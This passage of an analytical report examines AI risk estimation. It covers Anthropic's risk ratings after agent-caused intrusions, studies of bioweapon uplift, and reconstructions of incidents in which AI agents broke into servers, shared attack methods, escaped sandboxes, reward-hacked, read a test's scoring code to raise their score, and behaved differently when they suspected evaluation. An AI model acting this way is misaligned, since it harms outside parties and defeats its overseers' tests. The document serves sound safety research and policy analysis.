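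But this assessor would have expected such incidents only about 6% of the time. The other 94% or so of the time, the lack of incidents would have reduced the estimated risk from 0.11% to about 0.06%. If the risk itself isn't changing, a well-calibrated assessor should therefore make many small reductions for every large increase. Anthropic's published ratings went up in April and again in August. Two increases are too few to show a bias, and the models had become more capable between February and April, but a longer series of increases driven by surprises would suggest that the company's initial ratings are too low.

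There is better evidence that the February rating was less secure than it sounded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month also listed experience with prior models among its arguments. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the January intrusion to an early version of Opus 4.6, the same model the company rated in February. Its experience with its models therefore already included a break-in at a real organisation, though nobody at Anthropic knew it yet. If OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted the search, the August rating might well have stayed at "very low" with the same models.

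Finding the January incident earlier might not have changed the February rating, because Anthropic already knew about the underlying behaviour. It wrote in August that it had described both alignment issues behind the incidents in earlier system cards. Anthropic probably underestimated how easily these known faults could lead to real intrusions. A single incident can reveal this kind of mistake about the steps in a threat model, even though it provides little evidence about rates.

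Finding missed incidents should also change the estimate of how many others remain undiscovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different problem in the August report, a months-long gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards. Finding that gap made the company think other unknown gaps were more likely. For intrusions, however, the company's wider scan found no other cases as severe, which is evidence in the other direction. An assessor who raised the rating because of the incidents should be willing to lower it a little because of the scan.

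### What outside reviewers could check

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who see only a company's report can test whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they can't discover an incident that the company missed. Preparing logs for METR exposed the January intrusion, which suggests that access to logs can matter more than a careful reading of the argument.

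METR had more access when it assessed another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risk that AI automates research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material and concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews show that a reviewer can accept a company's overall rating while disputing an important part of the case for it, though their findings don't transfer to misalignment.

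### What the European code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice of method largely open. As Jackson and colleagues explain, it calls on signatories to both model and estimate systemic risks, the category for the most serious harms from the most advanced models. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and researchers haven't agreed on what they are. A developer could therefore defend either a simulation or a structured argument as state of the art, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

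The choice between a numerical estimate and a rating such as "low" matters more when a law sets a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analyst can use a simulation to estimate the chance that a year's damage will exceed $1 billion, and other experts can challenge the inputs. Nobody can compare a rating of "low" with that threshold unless the developer says what range of probabilities the rating covers.

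Such limits can be specific. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation requirement that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers can't justify a figure that precise, but they could give a rough range next to each verbal rating. They could also list which logs they had searched for incidents, when they searched them, and what they looked for. If Anthropic had included such a list in February, readers could have seen whether anyone had checked the cybersecurity tests for break-ins at real organisations.

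## Threat models of biological attack drawn from a few attackers

Analysts of ransomware can set a baseline from a long record of attacks. Analysts of bioterrorism rely mostly on two groups and one individual, who between them killed five people with biological agents:

| Attackers | Resources | What they did | Casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, Oregon, 1984 | A commune of several thousand people with its own medical laboratory | Contaminated restaurant salad bars, to test a plan for keeping voters at home on election day | 751 ill, no deaths |
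| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, 1990–1993 | Thousands of members, millions of dollars, and a programme head with doctoral training in virology | Released biological material in and around Tokyo several times | No known human casualties |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | The same | Released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway | 13 dead, many injured |
| A US government scientist, according to the FBI, 2001 | Access to secure government laboratories | Posted anthrax to journalists and members of Congress | 5 dead, 17 ill |

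Outsiders took a long time to learn what had happened in Oregon and Japan. Health officials in Oregon first blamed careless food handling, and investigators confirmed the attack about a year later, after the guru accused his own aides. Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Japanese police collected samples near one of the cult's buildings after neighbours complained of a smell, but that nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The fullest account of the biological programme is Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which draws on interviews with the cult's former leaders. If attacks on this scale can go unrecognised, smaller failed attacks probably have too.

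The anthrax letters led to two different threat models. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes the early one in CTC Sentinel (2026). The letters arrived weeks after September 11, 2001, and contained Islamist slogans, so they seemed to show that foreign terrorists now had weapons of mass destruction. This belief shaped President Bush's view of the threat before the invasion of Iraq. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, had acted alone. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. Accepting the FBI's account would shift an analyst's attention from foreign groups trying to acquire a weapon to people who already work with dangerous material.

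### Was skill the barrier?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that would-be attackers mainly lack tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. The designers of an anthrax weapon sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff couldn't produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site took another three years. Teams also held some of the necessary knowledge collectively, and it was lost when they split up. On this view, an AI model can only add written instructions, and a novice can't tell when they are wrong.

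Aum seems to fit this reading, since it had money, staff and a trained scientist but still failed. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the interviews with the cult's leaders, drew a similar lesson. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. But Bleek thinks the cult failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be less inept.

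In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the assumption that tacit knowledge is necessary to build biological weapons. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They list "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. In their tests, three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recreating a live virus. They conclude that safety assessments underestimate the risk, partly because of poor benchmarks.

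Each side has chosen cases that suit its argument. Ouagrham-Gormley's article mentions Aum only in passing and discusses neither Oregon nor the anthrax letters. A Soviet factory had to produce a military weapon reliably and in quantity, a much higher standard than the Oregon group had to meet to make 751 people ill. Brent and McKelvey's abstract mentions none of the three bioterrorism cases, and their Norwegian example, Anders Behring Breivik, is about chemistry, where Danzig would expect a recipe to be enough. Bleek mentions Breivik because his manifesto advocated biological weapons, though no evidence has emerged that he obtained any.

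Breivik is also a successful case picked from an unknown number of attempts. Bergen describes militants in Britain, Germany and India who tried to make the poison ricin between 2003 and 2025, none of whom used it as a weapon. Leaving them out is like leaving out the shuttle flights with no damage. Arrests explain some of these failures, however, so not all of them show a lack of skill.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) narrow the dispute by splitting tacit knowledge into parts. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where they work, estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 7,500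 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year. Most of these students have teachers and well-equipped laboratories, though, and they don't have to hide what they are doing.

The historical cases don't show which skills an attacker needs. Ivins, if he was the sender, had the most expertise of the attackers and was the only one to kill anyone with a biological agent. But he was also the only one who worked alone and the only one with access to government laboratories, so an analyst could attribute the deaths to any of these differences. The cases are also too few to give a useful estimate of how often attacks kill. Bleek counts only Aum and the anthrax letters as known attempts by non-state attackers to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. One of the two caused deaths, and Wilson's method gives an interval of 9% to 91% for the underlying rate.

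### Trials with novices

Researchers can test part of the dispute by giving people with little training harmless laboratory tasks and measuring whether AI helps them, an effect AI companies call "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or both the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

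This looks like good evidence for the skill barrier. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, as expected if novices need to see how things are done. But nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate the trial found, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. An analysis chosen afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

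AI helped much more when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two results is that text can't replace hands-on skill.

A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that bad advice was also responsible. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one task using the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people with AI requested the right materials but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which implied a severe problem with the hands-on lab work. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and the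 12 who finished make up 41% of that group.

Hands-on skill probably still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly failed anyway. Those 29 may also have been more careful in general, so correct advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. If they are right, the trial's main result describes models that attackers no longer have to rely on, and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about novices who can't spot errors matters less because newer models make fewer errors.

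### Which attackers the thresholds describe

Companies have to turn this dispute into rules about when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, most company frameworks ask whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction that materially improves their chance of making and using a weapon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

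In their own study, for Amazon, they asked novices to write attack plans, some with AI and some with only public tools such as a search engine. A third group planned without AI and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, although the graders rated some AI-assisted plans in other areas as equivalent to an expert's instructions.

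For the biological part, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject but excluded anyone with a completed degree in biology or a related field. This rule would have excluded both Ivins and the head of Aum's biological programme, so we can infer little from a negative result with novices about the kind of people who have made the most serious attempts so far. Novices are still a sensible group to study, because there are far more of them than trained virologists, and a small improvement across a large population could matter a great deal.

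Anthropic uses separate thresholds for these two concerns. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The other, CB-2, covers models that could replace rare expertise and help a capable team go further. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the company's November tests of Mythos 5.2 with experts. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours available without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

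Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Unless the company sets that score beforehand, it has the forking-paths problem again, because it could find a reason to call almost any result acceptable. It also has no past attack to check a threshold against for new kinds of weapon, so it has to choose a passing score by judgement.

### Attackers who change their plans

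Uplift trials measure what people can do if they try, but a risk estimate also needs the chance that someone will try, and by which route. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to calculate this for 28 biological agents. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk* explains that the department's model divided an attack into 17 stages, from the decision to attack to the government's response, and used experts' probabilities for the outcomes at each stage. In theory, the model could have about 350 million paths for a single agent, built from 5,448 probabilities.

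In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against using the model until DHS had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors and wrote that the part describing how disease spreads was more complex than the data could support. It also objected to treating terrorists' choices as random events, like equipment failures. The model's probabilities were "conditioned on past events", although terrorists look ahead and adjust to any weakness in the defences.

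For example, suppose that eight of ten plots a year target airports and two target railway stations. Half of the airport plots and 30% of the station plots succeed, which makes 4.6 successful attacks a year. New security then cuts the success rate at airports to 10%. If the plotters choose the same targets as before, successful attacks fall to 1.4 a year, a reduction of 70%. If they all switch to stations, successful attacks fall only to three a year, a reduction of 35%. In that case, an analyst who relied on past frequencies would have expected twice the actual reduction.

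The committee wanted DHS to calculate attackers' choices from their goals and from what they could see of the defences. DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already taken terrorists' intelligence into account when supplying the probabilities. It also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most damage. Real attackers don't know this, and even the government can't always predict it.

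Aum's history supports that last point, since the cult spent years on a biological programme that harmed nobody before turning to sarin. But if experts give one fixed probability for each choice, the DHS model can't show how attackers would respond to a defence that doesn't exist yet, even though DHS built it partly to guide spending on defences. A better model would include attackers who notice changes but sometimes misjudge them. If half of the airport plotters in the example switched to stations, the new security would reduce successful attacks by about 52%.

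If one AI model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test based on this idea. The company gave novices five hours to plan a known kind of biological attack, some with its Beam model and others with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The group using Beam scored lower, but the study was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Even a reliable result would show only how much risk releasing Beam adds. If Kimi K3 is already dangerous, an equally dangerous second model would appear to add little.

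### What more incidents could show, and what experiments could

Only real events can show how often people attempt biological attacks, whether they are mostly novices or specialists, and whether they switch methods when defences change. Laboratory studies can't show this because their volunteers have no wish to kill anyone and no police to avoid. Bergen notes that terrorists have usually preferred guns and vehicles, which are easier to use. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. Biological attacks may therefore be rare as much because attackers prefer other weapons as because they lack skill, and AI might not change that preference even if it removed the technical barrier.

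Completed attacks will probably never provide enough data to compare kinds of attacker. Suppose experts succeed half the time and amateurs 10% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 20 attempts by each group. At the past rate of three main attackers in 42 years, those 40 attempts would take more than 500 years. Near misses are more common. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases are a reason to study trained users as well as novices, but they can't show which group is more dangerous, because they include only what one company noticed and chose to report.

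Experiments can settle much of the argument about skill without another attack. A larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial would need about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Researchers could also compare novices who use a current AI model, novices who follow error-free written instructions and novices who work beside an expert, all on harmless tasks. If the written instructions helped as much as the expert, Brent and McKelvey would be right that words can replace hands-on training for those tasks. If only the expert helped, Ouagrham-Gormley would be right that the tasks require hands-on training, and better AI advice would make little difference. The trial would still leave out obtaining materials, building a laboratory in secret and making the separate steps work together, which Ouagrham-Gormley considers a large part of the difficulty.

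## Safety tests and training built around known failures

AI developers can rerun an AI incident, which nobody can ethically do with a biological attack. Several teams recreated the events of summer 2026 in simulation to see which models would misbehave in the same way. Anthropic now includes its simulations in the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. A developer can also train the next model until it passes. Such testing and training help only if the results also hold in situations that nobody recreated, and several experiments from 2026 tested whether they do.

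### Rebuilding the Hugging Face incident

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether existing tests could have predicted the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In a talk, OpenAI had reduced the incident to four steps, and the researchers built a small simulated environment for each. Every task was impossible to complete by permitted means. They ran nine publicly available models 64 times each per step, though safeguards stopped GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash from attempting the last two steps. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each step's behaviour occurred, and the researchers also read many of the logs.

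| What agents did in the incident | How often models did it in the reconstruction |
| --- | --- |
| Left files on a shared server where they had no business writing | The Chinese model GLM 5.2 did so in 7 of 64 runs, and tried to break through the server in all 64 |
| Asked other agents for help | Rarely |
| Shared attack methods with other agents | Often for some models, rarely for others |
| Used a shared method to reach outside systems | Attempts in nearly every run |

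The third step shows how much behavior can change between two versions of one model. GLM 5.2 mentioned other agents in its reasoning only 2% of the time, despite obvious signs of them. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92% of the time and often then shared what it had found. A team that had tested only GLM 5.2 could have concluded that agents ignore one another, which would have been wrong for GLM 5.3.

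Requests for help were rare, but they became much more common when Slocum and colleagues added one line telling the model it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. Even a rare behaviour can matter when many agents run at once. Suppose one agent in 1,000 asks for help. A test of 64 runs would miss this 94% of the time, but among 700 agents, roughly the number in the real incident, there would be a 50% chance that at least one asked. The agents would then no longer be independent, because the others could read the request and answer it.

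The reconstruction differed from the real event in three main ways. The environments were simpler, which may have pushed the rates up by leaving agents with fewer things to try. A program posted notes from imaginary agents, so no group of real agents interacted. In the second step, Slocum and colleagues also planted notes hinting that other agents had files like the missing one. The rate of requests depended strongly on these notes, and the researchers didn't know what the notes in the real event had contained. The results show that public models can produce each of the four behaviours. But no model had to go through all four in sequence, so the rates can't be combined into a probability for the whole incident.

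Some agents also exploited a flaw in the service that hosted the test, downloaded the source code and read how the scoring worked. They then inferred that asking for help, the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure, would raise their score. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs.

In the first step, GLM 5.2 expressed doubts about making up data in 47 of 64 runs but about hacking in only two, and it went ahead with the hacking both times. One possible reason is that fabrication is a familiar fault that developers already test for and train against, while breaking through an internal server to finish a spreadsheet was not.

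### Searching for failures automatically

Slocum and colleagues found that standard alignment tests don't measure most of these behaviours, and that safety researchers hadn't singled them out as especially worrying. Slocum's team writes that they "succeeded only because we knew what we were looking for". Anthropic's tests had similarly never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

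The obvious remedy is to automate the search. Slocum and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, simulates the environment and tries to elicit misbehaviour from another. They gave it a general description of each behaviour and almost no information about the incident. Petri reproduced all four behaviours, but the requests for help took so many attempts that they accounted for most of the cost.

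The cost rises quickly as a behaviour gets rarer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for an 80% chance of at least one success is

ln(0.2) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 1.6/p

An 80% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once takes about 160 attempts if it appears once in 100 attempts, and about 1,600 if it appears once in 1,000. Slocum and colleagues also tried having another agent review each batch of attempts and suggest what to try next. For the requests for help, this reduced the computing needed for an 80% chance by a factor of 2.2, which would reduce 160 attempts to about 73.

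The search still needs a description of the failure. Before July, somebody would have had to think of agents asking one another for help and decide that it was worth searching for. Slocum and colleagues say they didn't address this part of the problem. Their method can find other situations that produce the same behaviour, which makes a test less dependent on the details of an incident, but it can't identify new behaviours to test for.

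### Copies of an incident that disagree

Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. Slocum and colleagues had seen models attempt an attack in nearly every run of the corresponding step. The two teams mostly used different models, and Anthropic told its models that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. A developer could therefore rate the same danger as negligible or severe depending on which reconstruction it ran.

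The UK AI Security Institute rebuilt its own incident more broadly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and they recorded how far the model went towards attacking a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Four of the eight models also appear in two of Anthropic's simulations:

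| Model | Anthropic's capture-the-flag test: any severely harmful action | Anthropic's sandbox test: attempt to get out | AISI's test: attempt to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of these four on every test, which is good evidence that it had an unusual problem. The size of Mythos 5.1's improvement is much less consistent across tests. The rate fell by a factor of 2.5 on Anthropic's capture-the-flag test and 200 on AISI's. Scoring explains part of the gap, because Anthropic counted steps such as faking an identity, while the AISI figures cover only the last stage of an attack.

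Anthropic's models also rank differently on its two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of sandbox escapes, at 70%, but a fairly low rate of severe harm on the other test, at 27%. Across the eight models given both tests, the rank correlation is zero. Eight models are too few to show that the two behaviours are unrelated, and some of the differences in rank are tiny. But a company that ran only one of these tests would have learned little about how its models compared on the other.

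A model can also score zero on a test for a behaviour and still show that behaviour elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's simulation, but Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a real sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens, but the test result didn't predict this held-out case.

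### Training against one benchmark

A test built around a known failure becomes riskier to rely on when developers train against it, because the model can learn to pass the test and still have the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured how much of the improvement on such tests carries over beyond them. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

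They measured success by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on a benchmark:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, training has closed half of the gap to full resistance. If it resists only 55% afterwards, the gap has grown by 12.5%, so the result is −12.5%.

One team of agents saw its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had never worked on, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. The model had learned to handle the first benchmark's version of the attack and was no better, or slightly worse, at handling the others.

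A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it, gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then ran each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't worked on. For all three teams, the average change in score was no more than 0.03 in either direction, where a perfect score is 1.

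The jailbreak experiment also shows that a model can do well on a single test without solving the problem, since one that refuses everything will refuse every harmful request. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check on whether the model still answered harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 29%. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%.

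### Training against several benchmarks

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each fault. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three quite different ways. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method that fits only some of the benchmarks earns no credit. For example, closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

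The highest-scoring method for each fault was then tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It beat the untrained model on all ten faults. If the training had made no difference and each result were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The single-benchmark experiments covered only two of the ten faults, so the comparison is incomplete, but it strongly suggests that varied tests are much harder to overfit than a single one.

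The winners' scores on the benchmarks they trained against are too high, though. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per fault, so luck probably inflated the best score, as it did with the trading strategies. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error in each score had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the winner would appear about eight points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In 26 cases, an agent tried to exploit it by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

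The held-out results avoid this bias as long as nobody uses them to choose a method. For their later tests, Chen and colleagues chose whichever leading method had the best held-out score, so they needed another test that had played no part in any choice. They used Petri, and the chosen methods reduced nearly every fault there too.

For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher benchmark score meant better behaviour in Petri, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 2.1. The agents' later progress may have consisted largely of fitting the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, including that small models may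 have a limit on how safe they can become, and they treat the matter as open.

This evidence all comes from new tests of a known fault. A model trained to resist deception was given another deception test, and nobody checked whether it had become less likely to ask other agents for help with a break-in. Chen and colleagues write that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or looked too minor in weaker models, which leaves their agents with nothing to improve against. Most of the behaviours behind the Hugging Face incident had no benchmark until July.

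### Training on cases or on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared narrower and broader kinds of training on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why.

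The first result agrees with the single-benchmark experiments. Cases copied from one test share many accidental features, and a model can learn those instead of the principle. Advice to people with many different problems has less in common apart from the reasons behind it, so a model may have to learn those reasons. That would explain why training on the broader material generalized, although its variety may also have helped in other ways.

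Broad training doesn't always work, either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training can carry over to very different situations, since Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice.

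AISI's work on Mythos 5 includes an example of a narrow context. Järviniemi and colleagues took the model's notes from just before its attack on the software maintainer and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that he was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section to the notes with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

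Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the alignment training behind Mythos 5 may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to test this. If they are right, testing a model by asking it what it would do in a dilemma could greatly overestimate how well it behaves ten hours into a task it can't finish.

Bad behaviour can also spread from training to different situations. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on exercises that encouraged reward hacking. In the company's simplified Hugging Face scenario, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the production models never did. Removing the flawed exercises might therefore prevent failures that look nothing like them. A fix modelled on a single incident would be unlikely to have such a broad effect.

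### What a fall from 39% to 3.1% means

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards. Before release, the company put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5's rate was 59% in Anthropic's September sandbox test, so figures from the two tests shouldn't be compared directly.

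The rate fell thirteenfold, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the new model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and otherwise overstepped as often as Mythos 5 did, it would need to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for awareness alone to reduce the rate from 39% to 3.1%.

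Whether 92% is realistic depends on how researchers measure awareness:

- AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests. At that level, awareness alone could bring 39% down to 1.6%.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure of 43% from Anthropic's own audits. It counts only transcripts in which readings of the model's internal state connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice. At 43%, awareness would bring the rate down only to about 22%, which is just under half of the fall.

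Neither figure comes from the weakened-sandbox test, so neither can be used to work out how much of the improvement there was real. Together they are consistent with awareness explaining anything from under half of the improvement to all of it, or even less if a model that suspects a test sometimes misbehaves anyway. The figure corresponding to the 43% was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes its behavior.

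Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, but it may see no harm in attacking the outside world if it thinks that world is fake. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, every run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful involved such a belief. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

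AISI found the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. In 89% of runs, the model correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might attempt such attacks less often in an exercise it took to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still outside the rules of the task, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. There is good reason to agree with them, because Mythos 5 had also called the maintainer simulated when he was real.

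### Better training or better guessing

Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 scenarios. AISI says it can't confidently credit better alignment for the improvement, but it doesn't claim that awareness of being evaluated explains it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates the difference between Anthropic and AISI by describing them as disagreeing over whether improved training or this awareness is the explanation.

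In September, Anthropic proposed that newer training exercises had reduced biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away evidence that a target was real. It measured this habit by running 12 simulated scenarios five times each and scoring them from one (best) to ten. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The company hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it could hardly have tuned those models to this test. That makes the result more convincing than a good score on a test the models had been trained to pass.

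The improvement wasn't steady, however. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, averaged about 2.4, better than Mythos 5. These scenarios were simulations too, so a model that suspected an alignment test could have reasoned more carefully for that reason alone.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment in which it added more alignment exercises to a model's training. The model then showed less biased reasoning on scenarios held out of that training. The experiment varied the training itself, which a comparison between finished models can't do. The result would still be misleading if the extra exercises had also taught the model to recognize alignment tests.

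The evidence for awareness comes from AISI's reading of the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time, so it may have been able to suspect a test more often than its written reasoning showed. They also thought awareness might partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models in the experiment with the maintainer.

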